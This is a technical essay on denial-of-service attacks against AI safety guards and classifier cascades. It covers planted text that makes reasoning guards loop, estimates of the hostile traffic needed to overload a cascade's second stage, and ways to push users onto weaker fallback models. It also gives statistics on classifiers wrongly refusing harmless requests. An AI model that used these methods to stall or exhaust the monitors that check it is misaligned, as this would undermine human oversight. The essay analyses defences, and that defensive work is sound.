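With the timeout, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions. This is much stronger evidence than the drop from five completed tasks to three, which could easily be chance with only ten tasks and an agent that fails half of them anyway. If blocks were independent, a five-action task would avoid them all less than 1% of the time at this 62% block rate. Three tasks still succeeded, so the blocks were probably concentrated in certain tasks, or the agent found another way to finish.

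With the 30-second timeout, the average guard time per step was almost twice the limit and longer than with no timeout. The paper doesn't explain why, but an agent that retries a blocked action would start a new check each time, and several checks could count towards the same step. An operator who fails closed should therefore also limit retries.

A third possibility is to ask a person. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a blogger's analysis of Anthropic's coding agent, reports that a timeout, an error or an unreadable verdict from the agent's automatic check always blocks the action, and that the user can then confirm it manually. Work can therefore continue if the user is present. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company built the check because people who have to approve every action stop paying attention. An attacker who keeps the check from answering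 would bring that problem back.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a more selective policy for robots. Its gate fails closed for ordinary actions, and the paper acknowledges that this reduces availability when the gate, the clock or the network is down. The policy approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. A coding agent could similarly have standing permission to save its work and report that the guard isn't responding. The task would still be late, but the user wouldn't lose the work already done.

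### What a token cap does and doesn't solve

A token cap on the guard's analysis raises the same question as a timeout, because a guard that reaches the cap may not have given a verdict. Zhou and colleagues conclude that caps only shift the failure from one form to another. This is fair for the poisoned task, but a cap can still reduce the load on the system. Gu and colleagues point out that capping output limits the work of decoding, though not the work of reading the prompt.

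The longest check in the LangGraph test ran for 12 minutes before it hit a cap of about 82,000 tokens, more than 100 times the normal length. At the same speed, a cap of 2,000 tokens would have ended it in about 18 seconds. The attacker could still have blocked the poisoned task, but the other agents would have waited only briefly.

A cap set too low blocks harmless actions, and an agent's many steps make this worse. *TRACE* (2026) reports how many tokens two methods spend on safety reasoning in harmless conversations. In both, the model reasons about safety before it answers, so they aren't agent guards, but they give an idea of how much the length of safety reasoning varies. TRACE's own method averaged 251 tokens and stayed under 320 in 95% of cases. The other, STAIR, averaged 594 and stayed under 1,230 in 95% of cases.

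Suppose an operator sets the cap at the 95% mark and fails closed. One harmless check in 20 then ends without a verdict. If the checks are independent, the chance that a task of n actions loses at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^n

If a guard's token cap is set at the 95th percentile of its normal analysis length, a harmless task with 20 actions has a 64% chance of having at least one check cut off, assuming the checks are independent. The chance falls to 18% with a cap at the 99th percentile and 2% at the 99.9th. The cap therefore has to be well above the normal length, which adds little to the maximum cost of a check if the guard's analyses are all about equally long. A cap of 1,000 tokens is three times TRACE's 95th percentile and, at $20 per million tokens, limits the output cost of each check to 2 cents. The same cap would cut off more than 5% of STAIR's harmless checks.

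### Screening the text and watching the output

Zhou and colleagues tested a second defence, a classifier that checks text for prompt injections before the guard reads it. It gave familiar injections a probability of 1 of being injections, but gave the planted text a probability below 0.001. A search for improbable strings also finds nothing, because the planted text is fluent. Filters failed against OverThink in a similar way. However, the researchers tried only one such classifier, and it had not been trained on examples of this attack.

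The guard's output may be easier to monitor than its input. The model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, averaged 0.132 bits in the looping analyses and 0.264 bits in normal ones. Ordinary software should also be able to count more than ten repetitions easily. Loop detection failed against the Chatter Attack's reworded doubts, but it might stop many of the worst cases here. It would miss the output of guards like GPT-4o mini that write at great length without looping. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this defence.

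*When Reasoning Goes Astray* proposes a more elaborate monitor called RADAR. It uses the model's attention, meaning how strongly each new token draws on earlier text, to detect repetitive or excessive reasoning, and then intervenes. The method is meant to preserve useful reflection, which a plain cap can't do. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with guards that run on somebody else's closed model.

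### Are stronger guards more vulnerable?

Zhou and colleagues also argue against switching to a more capable guard. In their view, stronger models produce longer loops because they follow instructions more faithfully, including the planted ones. Their own test of one planted text on three models for the web-shopping guard gives the opposite impression:

| Guard model | Increase in time | Increase in tokens |
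|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.9-fold | 4.5-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6-fold | 39.3-fold |

GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model without reasoning training, had by far the largest increase. Qwen3.5-9B had the smallest, even though the researchers had developed the text on it. They note this and suggest that willingness to follow instructions matters more than depth of reasoning. That may be right, but it doesn't support a warning against stronger reasoning models.

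The study also doesn't establish that weaker models are more vulnerable. GPT-4o mini normally writes short analyses, which inflates the factor by which its output grows under attack. In the main experiment, it wrote the fewest characters under attack of all eight models, on every benchmark and with both versions of the attack. The study lacks a fair test, which would compare small and large models from one family on the same tasks and report the tokens added as well as the factor.

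The choice of models also limits how far the results apply to current products. The only Anthropic and OpenAI models among the eight, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024. Newer models can behave quite differently. For example, o3 tends to dismiss OverThink's puzzles, although a guard may be less likely to dismiss text that bears on its own task.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the study. Gu and colleagues report its main figures in their survey but didn't repeat the experiments. *OTora*, presented at ICML 2026, studies a related attack that prolongs reasoning or tool use in an agent rather than a guard. The basic finding is plausible because it held for eight models from different developers, but the exact factors come from one group's work.

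### Guards that learn to stop early

ShieldAgent resisted the attack best of the guards in the desktop tests. Its developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write a brief analysis and then a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". It checks each action in three ways. Each check normally takes about 170 tokens, and the three together take 504 tokens and 12.4 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues report that this training made ShieldAgent resist planted text. To get their 14-fold increase in time, they had to force the model to keep generating after it would have stopped. Two of the three checks then ran to a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a single action took 178.6 seconds. But their description of the attacker rules out any change to how the guard runs. The result shows what happens if someone gains control of the serving software, and that person could switch the guard off instead. The paper gives no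 figure for planted text alone, so it isn't clear how fully ShieldAgent resisted it.

Training on short verdicts helps because it makes a guard more likely to stop at each step. ShieldAgent's training examples each contain a short analysis and end directly after the label. The model therefore tends to keep its analysis short, and once it has written "safe" or "unsafe", the end-of-sequence token is very likely. Planted text would have to overcome both tendencies. Special training alone does not protect a guard. TS-Guard-8B is also purpose-built, but its developers trained it to write out its reasoning, and its analysis grew 45-fold. The researchers also used TS-Guard-8B to develop the attack, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference.

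Llama Guard 3's short verdicts give no reason for blocking an action, so a person who reviews the decision has to reread the whole context. SAFETY SENTRY's 78 tokens, which include a reason and sometimes a question for the user, are a reasonable compromise. A guard that gives short verdicts may also miss dangers that can be found only by working through several pieces of evidence, which is why operators adopted reasoning guards. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) sensibly holds that the gain in accuracy must be large enough to justify the extra tokens.

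A guard can also leave out the written analysis unless somebody asks for it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard that reasons in its internal numerical states and can reconstruct an explanation in words afterwards. If the number of internal steps is fixed, planted text can't prolong the decision. The operator could request explanations only for blocked actions and cap their length.

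Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, seems to combine some of these ideas. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from 14 August 2026, an automatic check would review actions by default in new sessions on several paid plans. Zhou and colleagues describe this check as similar to the one in OpenHands, where the agent's own model judges the risk, but the documentation that Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a separate model that reviews the conversation before each action.

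According to Anthropic, fixed rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval apply before the model-based check, and nothing in a web page can make them take longer. InfoQ (2026) reports that the check itself has two stages. According to a developer's notes, *Claude Code's auto mode uses two-layer defense with Sonnet 4.6 classifier*, the first stage answers yes or no in a single token, and the model writes out its reasoning only if that stage flags the action. To prolong the reasoning in such a cascade, an attacker would first have to get an action flagged.

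According to the same notes, the check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If so, text on a web page would reach it only when the agent copied that text into a command. The check would also have less evidence of why the agent chose a strange action, but it could still block the action for being strange. Zhou and colleagues couldn't measure how well this design resists their attack, because commercial coding agents don't show the output of their guards.

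## Anthropic's classifiers: the price of filtering every exchange

Anthropic also uses a cascade to screen conversations for help with weapons, and it has published how much compute its filters use and how often they refuse requests. These filters are classifiers rather than reasoning guards, so planted text can't make them run longer. But an attacker may be able to make the cascade send more text to the classifier that uses more compute.

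*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses these rules to write training examples for the classifiers. One classifier reads the user's whole input. A second reads only the model's answer and estimates after every token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

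The researchers tuned an early prototype to let very little through, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version used a smaller model and rules that covered only chemical weapons. It added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

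### How the second version became cheaper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer alongside it, a batch of tokens at a time. This took 50% more compute because a larger model now read the answers.

Anthropic then added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and sends about 10% to a second classifier, which takes roughly three times as much compute to run. Flagged exchanges get another check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can flag plenty of harmless text without bothering users.

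The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the main model already produces for each token. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small classifier. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. About 5.5% of traffic goes to the second classifier, and the final score combines the probe's score with that classifier's.

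| System | What reads every exchange | Computation (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Refused per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | One larger classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Production version | A probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

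Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the production version's overhead at roughly 1% of the main model's computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. For a request that costs $0.014, filtering adds about a seventieth of a cent, down from about a third of a cent. Only part of this saving comes from the cascade, because newer models and better software had already cut the cost of running the second classifier to a third of the original exchange classifier's.

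The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the paper's own comparison, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that system is only about a third. The production version also refuses more than the two designs that came just before it. Most of the reported improvement may come from thresholds chosen to allow fewer refusals. Sharma and colleagues allowed false positives on up to 5% of single messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues set the last-generation system to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat.

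The two figures also measure different things. The 0.38 points are an increase across conversations, under rules about chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is a share of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Those queries were measured in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. A conversation can contain many queries, each with its own chance of a refusal.

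### How many people a refusal rate affects

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier blocks 10,000 of every 10 million harmless requests. At 0.38% it blocks 38,000, and at the prototype's 44% it would block 4.4 million. The number of people affected is somewhat smaller, since some will try again and be counted more than once.

Anthropic's summary says the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, but the paper counts every refused query. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the table's last column gives an upper limit on the number of wrongly refused requests.

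These mistakes also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of 10 million requests concerned chemistry or biology, and all 5,000 refusals fell on them, 5% of those requests would be refused, and a chemist who sent 20 a day would be refused about once a day.

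### The cost when more text reaches the second stage

The overhead of a two-stage cascade is:

overhead = c1 + r × c2

Here c1 and c2 are the compute used by the first and second stages as shares of the main model's compute, and r is the share of exchanges sent to the second stage. With c1 = 1% and c2 = 50%, the overhead is 3.5% if 5% of exchanges go to the second stage and 51% if all of them do.

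The formula closely matches Anthropic's results. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the design with the small classifier uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The production version uses about an eighth of that, or 0.055 units, because the probe needs almost no compute. This matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Design | Normal cost | Cost if everything is sent on | Increase |
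|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier first, 10% sent on | 0.43 | 1.33 | 3-fold |
| Probe first, 5.5% sent on | 0.055 | 1.00 | 18-fold |

The more efficient design can therefore exceed its average compute use by a much larger factor. Gu and colleagues note more generally in their survey that when a system adapts its work to the input, an attacker can undo the savings. For Anthropic, an 18-fold increase in an overhead of roughly 1% would bring it to about 18%, still less than the first version's constant overhead. Anthropic could probably afford that, but running out of hardware for the second stage is a more serious danger.

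Suppose a cascade normally sends on 5% of exchanges and has enough second-stage hardware for 10%. If a share a of all traffic is hostile and always goes to the second stage, then:

r = a + (1 − a) × 5%

This reaches 10% when a is about 5.3%. An operator who has planned for twice the average load can therefore run out of capacity when one request in 19 is hostile, and one who has planned for exactly the average has no margin. On a service with 10 million requests a day, one in 19 is more than half a million, too many for a few accounts to send. Text planted on a popular page might produce that many through other people's requests. A disease outbreak could also overload the service if it made enough people ask about viruses.

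The attack can also work without the system refusing any of the attacker's requests. Anthropic's second stage receives 5.5% of traffic, but the system refuses only 0.05%, so it allows more than 99% of the exchanges that reach the second stage. An operator should track r as well as refusals, because refusals alone could miss the attack until the queue grows.

### Evidence from image recognition

The clearest evidence that an attacker can raise r comes from systems that classify pictures. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a design in which a small model on a local device answers when it is confident and sends other pictures to a larger model in the cloud. Confidence is measured as the gap between the probabilities of the small model's top two guesses. The attacker narrows this gap by making small changes to a picture's pixels.

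| What the attacker has | Normally sent to the cloud | Sent under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The small model and its confidence rule | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Only the knowledge of where each picture went, with up to 31 tries | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| One fixed pattern, prepared in advance for all pictures | 45.9% | 78.8% |
| A similar model | 46.3% | 69.4% |

The researchers then simulated the effect on other users, using processing times measured on a real chip. Fifty pictures arrived each second. Normally 23 of them went to the cloud model, which could handle about 36.5 a second. When half of the pictures came from attackers and all of those went to the cloud, the model's load rose to its capacity, although the total was still fifty pictures a second.

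When pictures arrived at random, the attack raised legitimate users' 99th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 1% of their cloud requests exceeded, 10.46-fold. With other arrival patterns, the increase ranged from 2.3-fold to 12.8-fold, mainly because the delay without an attack varied between 133 and 757 milliseconds. The delay under attack was always between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds.

The simulation is limited because its cloud model handled one picture at a time, its delays excluded network time, and half of its traffic was hostile, which is a large share. But a safety cascade could be easier to overload than the simulated system. The cloud model already received 46% of the pictures, so its load could only about double. If a cascade normally forwards 5% of traffic to its second stage, that stage's load could rise 20-fold. With the same proportion of spare capacity as the simulated system,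 it would reach capacity when about 3% of traffic was hostile.

The image system also has an easier fallback when the cloud is full, because it can return the small model's answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that the strictest version of their defence, which limits how many pictures enter the cloud queue, lowers overall accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5% because it uses this fallback. In a safety cascade, the exchanges waiting for the second stage are those the first stage found suspicious, so letting them through would defeat the purpose of the filter. Refusing all of them would raise Anthropic's refusal rate from 0.05% to 5.5%.

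A compromise is to let the first stage decide alone, with a higher threshold for refusing an exchange than for sending it to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues found that the first-stage probe by itself caught nearly as many known attacks as the second classifier. This setting might therefore be tolerable in an emergency, though scientists would probably see more false alarms.

### What is known about safety cascades

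No published study seems to have tested an attack that overloads the second stage of a safety cascade. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) reports the nearest test on text, an attack on ordinary cascades, in which a small language model answers first and a decision module calls a stronger one if the answer seems inadequate. Adding text to the request increased token costs by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. These are the largest increases across 33 cascades, and an average would better indicate the usual risk.

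Studies of safety cascades show that r can change a great deal even when nobody is trying to exhaust capacity. *D²-Monitor* (2026) describes a cascade for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. Most of the exchanges that reached its second stage came from prompts written to get past the filter. The paper presents this as a success, and it is one for catching misuse, but it also means that people can write text that reliably triggers the second stage, which takes more compute.

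The operator's own settings can also increase the number of prompts that reach later stages. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), the first stage sent on 43% of prompts when it needed a confidence of 0.95 to decide alone, and 62% when it needed 0.99. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), two settings for toxic content interacted badly and sent most samples to the last stage, raising the average delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds.

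An attack on Anthropic's cascade seems feasible in principle, but it is hard to say how well it would work. The GateDrain attacks rely on tiny changes to pixels, which have no exact equivalent in text, outsiders can't see the probe's scores, and nobody has measured how much traffic an attack would take. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its output. That helps against someone who wants harmful text to look harmless, but an attacker who wants to fill the second stage needs to make harmless text look suspicious, which is probably easier.

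### When another model answers

A user whose request is wrongly flagged may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's apps automatically rerun many blocked requests on a less capable model and tell the user. For Opus 5.5, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or the development of advanced language models go to Opus 5. The apps block attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning outright, and they also block a request if the second model's own filters flag it.

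Fallback matters more for newer models because their filters cover more subjects. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

When safeguards divert a request to another model, the user keeps the conversation and usually gets an answer, but the answer may be worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents on long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, which scored 15.8% on the whole test. The combined score of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. The diverted tasks may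 have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point gap is only a rough estimate of the quality a user loses.

A false alarm can also affect later answers, because the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, the original text may trigger the filter again. The filters check web results, files and stored memories as well as the user's messages, so someone who plants text there to cause a false alarm may no longer block the answer, but can still push the user onto a weaker model.

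Applications built on Claude don't get this protection automatically. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers have to switch it on, and the built-in version doesn't work for batches of requests. The user also waits for the failed attempt before the second model starts. For the usual example of 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, with both models at the prices used earlier, the costs are:

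| What happens | Cost |
|---|---|
| The first model answers | $0.014 |
| Cybersecurity refusal before any output, then fallback | $0.014 |
| Biology refusal before any output, then fallback | $0.018 |
| Refusal after 300 tokens, then a complete new answer | $0.024 |

Anthropic charges for biology refusals, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says false positives are rare in this category, but a biologist whose harmless request is flagged still pays for the refusal.

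The fallback model also needs spare capacity. If it is overloaded or the application has reached its rate limit for that model, the user gets the original refusal. Suppose an application makes 1,000 requests a minute and can send at most 50 a minute to the fallback model. If filters flag 0.5% of requests, the fallback model can handle all five. If planted text raises that share to 10%, 100 requests a minute are flagged and half of them are refused.

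## Budgets, queues and rate limits that bound the cost

The rate limit behind those refusals is meant to stop one application from using up the fallback model's capacity. Such limits restrict how much work a request, task or customer can cause, even when no detector recognises an attack. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb got past three detectors, which checked the input, the output or both, in 98.4 to 99.8% of attempts. They point out that attackers can keep getting better at fooling a detector, whereas a firm token cap holds whatever the prompt contains. The cap also affects honest users who need more tokens than it allows, and the operator decides how many of them to cut off.

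### The path of a request

A request to an application with all the common limits would meet them in roughly this order:

| Defence | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Anonymous use | Attackers with many accounts; text planted for honest users |
| Token-based rate limit | Tokens per account per minute | Slow, steady overuse |
| Input cap | The work of reading the prompt | Short prompts with long answers |
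| Cheap filter | Known attacks and obvious misuse | Requests that look harmless |
| Scheduler | How long one customer can delay others | The total amount of work |
| Output and reasoning cap | The length of one answer | Many answers in a row |
| Per-task budget | All the calls made for one task | Many separate tasks |
| Spending cap | The monthly bill | Loss of service once the money runs out |

To bound the cost, a rate limit has to count tokens. According to *Rate limits*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, customers on the lowest of three standard tiers can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute but receive only 400,000 output tokens a minute. If every answer ran to 32,000 tokens, the token limit would allow about 12 answers a minute, while the request limit alone would allow 4,000.

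Authentication and per-account limits protect much less against planted text. In an OverThink attack, the request comes from an honest user, so the extra reasoning counts against that user's allowance. Filtering the retrieved text may help, and the later caps still apply because they don't depend on who caused the work. The input cap should apply after the application adds retrieved pages, files and earlier messages to the prompt, or it won't cover most of the model's input.

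For agents, the per-task budget matters most. The agent in the earlier example cost $5.50 over 50 steps, though none of its replies was longer than 200 tokens. A budget of $1 would stop it after 20 steps. That budget has to include the guard's checks, retries and any calls that other agents make for the task.

### Limiting the work or only the results

Some limits come too late to save any computation. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit what enters a stage that needs heavy computation, from emission caps, which limit what leaves it. Their example is object-detection software, which proposes many boxes around possible objects in a picture, compares the boxes with one another and discards duplicates. An attacker can flood it with false boxes.

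In one test, lowering the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10 cut the count under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal 5. But the software applies that limit after it has compared all the boxes, so the test doesn't show that the software did any less work. TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects through a video, limits the number of candidates before the comparison. This limit alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds.

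A language model's output cap limits both computation and output length, because each output token takes one decoding step. Other length limits can shorten the result without reducing the computation. If an application trims a reply to 500 words after the model finishes, the operator still pays for the full reply. A limit that covers only the visible answer leaves hidden reasoning unbounded. A search tool that returns five pages keeps the main model's prompt short, but it may have fetched and ranked hundreds.

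Limiting each stage separately doesn't limit the total. When TrackShield's developers tried their defence on a different tracker, a stage that ran before the capped one took about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds under attack. Similarly, if an agent may use 2,000 output tokens on each of 20 steps and another 1,000 on each step's guard check, a task can generate 60,000 tokens, costing $1.20, without exceeding either limit. A single budget shared by all stages would prevent this. Gu and colleagues found no published defence shown to bound a hostile workload end to end.

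### Why a few long requests make everyone wait

Cutting off long answers also helps the people behind them in the queue, and a textbook model shows how much. A single server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate, which mathematicians call a Poisson process. If λ requests arrive per unit of time and a request takes time S, then:

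load = λ × mean of S

mean wait = λ × mean of S² / (2 × (1 − load))

Let one unit be the 5 seconds that a 500-token answer takes at 100 tokens a second, and let an average of 0.7 requests arrive per unit:

| Requests | Load | Mean wait (units) | Mean wait (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take 1 unit | 70% | 1.17 | 6 seconds |
| 2% take 20 units | 96.6% | 92 | 7.7 minutes |
| Those 2% capped at 10 units | 82.6% | 6.0 | 30 seconds |
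| Those 2% capped at 5 units | 75.6% | 2.1 | 11 seconds |

The higher load explains only part of the delay. If requests of equal length produced the same 96.6% load, the mean wait would be about 20 units. The mean wait reaches 92 because the formula squares each request's processing time, so one 20-unit request counts as much as 400 normal ones. This is also why capping long requests at a quarter of their length cuts the wait by a factor of more than 40. If long requests made up about 2.3% of all requests, the load would pass 100% and the queue would grow indefinitely.

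The figure of 92 is a long-run average, and a brief attack would do less harm because the queue takes time to build up. More importantly, real servers batch requests, which is why length alone caused only small delays on vLLM. The simple queue is a much better model of a guard that handles one check at a time. A batching server starts to behave like the simple queue when its batch or memory is full.

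Reordering the queue has limited benefit. If the server knew which requests would take 20 units and always started the others first, the short requests would still wait 10 units on average, because a long request has to finish once it starts. The long requests, including any from honest users, would wait about 294 units, or 25 minutes. Servers also don't know the length of an answer in advance, so practical schedulers rely on what each customer has used so far.

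### Moving suspect users down the queue

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, present a defence that keeps a reputation score for every user. It works in three steps.

The system first groups requests by the resources they use. When a request finishes, the system compares its running time, peak memory, peak chip use, prompt length and answer length with the averages for normal traffic. One index measures how much the request consumed. Another measures how closely its pattern of time, memory and length resembles that of normal requests, so that a request with a long document doesn't count as an attack merely because it is large. The system can calculate both indexes only after a request finishes, so an attacker's first request runs before the system can react.

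Next, it reorders the queue each round so that the users with the highest scores go first. Requests that look normal on both indexes raise a user's score, and requests that look abnormal on both lower it in proportion to what they consumed. Users who have waited a long time regain some of their score.

Finally, it shortens suspect answers. Each user gets a length limit:

limit = L_min + (score / starting score) × (L_max − L_min)

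L_max is the system's maximum output length, and L_min is twice the average answer length. With an average of 500 tokens and a maximum of 32,000, a user with half the starting score has a limit of 16,500 tokens, and one with a tenth has a limit of 4,100. Past the limit, the system makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text repeats itself. This doesn't guarantee that the output stops, so the system also needs a hard cap. New users start with the full 32,000-token limit, which favours attackers who can keep opening accounts.

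Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested PD3F on their own servers with six open models and three attacks, including AutoDoS and poisoned fine-tuning. In most scenarios, honest users completed more than four times as many requests per minute as when the server took requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as when users took turns. The results for each model, compared with serving in order of arrival, are more mixed:

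| Model | All requests completed per minute, under attack | Total time, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama8B | 2.6 times as many | 15% shorter |
| Llama70B | 2.1 times as many | 67% longer |
| Mistral7B | 2.2 times as many | 5% longer |
| Qwen7B | 2.0 times as many | 9% shorter |
| Qwen14B | 1.3 times as many | 17% shorter |
| Qwen72B | 1.2 times as many | 20% shorter |

The paper describes performance without an attack as comparable, but on Llama70B the total time rose from 4,750 to 7,916 seconds. Judging by the published figures, each run covered only 50 requests, so a few unusually long answers could explain much of the increase. The small improvements on other models are equally uncertain.

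The system flagged 90 to 100% of attack requests, and 93 to 100% of the requests it flagged were attacks. All three attacks are older than PD3F. An attacker who knows how the indexes work might stay just inside the normal range.

### Fair shares by tokens served

A scheduler can also protect other users without identifying suspicious ones. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduces the Virtual Token Counter, which tracks how much service each customer has received and gives priority to whoever has received the least. The counter goes up with every token the model generates, so the scheduler doesn't need to predict the length of an answer. The method also works with continuous batching.

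Suppose two customers start with equal counters and the scheduler counts only output tokens. If one receives a 32,000-token answer, the other can receive 64 answers of 500 tokens before the first has priority again. The scheduler also raises a customer's counter when they return to the queue after being away. Otherwise, their counter would be far behind the others, and they could monopolise the server until it caught up.

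The scheduler divides capacity about equally among busy accounts, so an attacker can get a larger share by controlling more of them. An attacker with one of ten busy accounts gets about a tenth of the server, but one with 90 of 100 gets about 90%. The scheduler also doesn't cap anyone's bill, because it uses whatever capacity is free.

*Equinox* (2025) criticises the Virtual Token Counter for relying on token counts, since equal totals can put unequal loads on a server. For example, 64 answers of 500 tokens and one answer of 32,000 tokens contain the same amount of output, but each stored token stays in the cache until its request finishes. With 1,000-token prompts, the single long answer therefore uses about 14 times as much memory over time, measured as stored tokens multiplied by the number of steps they stay in the cache. *Equinox* proposes two counters, one for the service users experience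 and one for the resources they use.

### Full memory despite short answers

An output cap limits how long one answer can occupy memory, but not the total memory that simultaneous requests use. Suppose a chip has 60 gigabytes free for the key-value cache. At 131,000 bytes per token, the cache can hold about 458,000 tokens. Under a 4,000-token output cap, fourteen requests with 28,000-token prompts and answers that reach the cap would fill almost all of it.

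Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack targets this shared memory. It first uses up the free cache, then adds just enough load to keep the server close to running out. The scheduler repeatedly has to evict running requests and restore them later, which adds work, and requests that don't fit hold up the ones behind them. An outsider can estimate how full the cache is from the speed of their own replies, because all users on the server slow down together.

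Gu and colleagues report that the attack made the wait for a first token 20 to 280 times as long. When Wang and colleagues tested vLLM with very long answers alone, that wait grew by less than 6%. The contrast suggests that operators should watch memory as closely as answer length.

A better limit would cover the total prompt and answer tokens that one customer has in memory at once. The server could also reserve memory for a request's longest permitted answer before starting the request, which would prevent most evictions. But if it reserves 5,000 tokens for a request that ends up using 1,500, 70% of the reservation is wasted and fewer people can use the server.

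Another option is to sort requests into pools by estimated length. Gu and colleagues cite a system that does this and avoids wasting four to eight times the necessary capacity. Its developers built it to save hardware and did not test it against attackers. The survey by Zhang and colleagues finds that many proposed mitigations likewise aim at efficiency more than security.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit

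All three large providers documented both short-term limits and monthly spending caps in 2026. The details come from OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's page of the same name, and Google's documentation for its Gemini interface:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap, by paid tier | $500, $5,000, $200,000 | $500, $1,000, $200,000 | $250, $2,000, $20,000 or more |
| Short-term limits | Requests and tokens | Requests, input tokens and output tokens | Requests, and $10, $50 or $200 of spending per 10 minutes |
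| How a long answer counts | By its declared maximum | By the tokens produced | By its price |

Anthropic arranges limits individually for its largest customers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how quickly usage can grow, so requests in a sudden surge can fail even when usage is within the ordinary limits.

OpenAI counts each request against the rate limit using the developer's declared maximum answer length or an estimate based on the prompt, whichever is larger. Under a limit of a million tokens a minute, a developer who declares a maximum of 32,000 can send only about 31 requests a minute, even if every answer is short. This discourages developers from leaving the maximum high. Anthropic ignores the declared maximum and counts output as the model produces it. This suits honest users whose answers vary in length better, but it gives developers no reason to set a low maximum.

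A monthly spending cap limits the bill from a denial-of-wallet attack, but an attacker who exhausts the cap causes an ordinary denial of service. A $500 cap covers about 35,700 normal requests at $0.014 each, but only 776 attack requests at $0.644 each. Once the cap is reached, Anthropic pauses the customer's access until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. The error message includes the time when access will resume, and retrying before then fails.

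The short-term limits determine how much warning the customer gets. On Google's lowest paid tier, someone spending $10 every 10 minutes would take a little over four hours to reach the listed $250 cap. Anthropic's limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute allows $8 of output a minute at $20 per million tokens, which would reach a $500 cap in about an hour. In either case, the customer would reach the cap before anyone read an alert emailed overnight.

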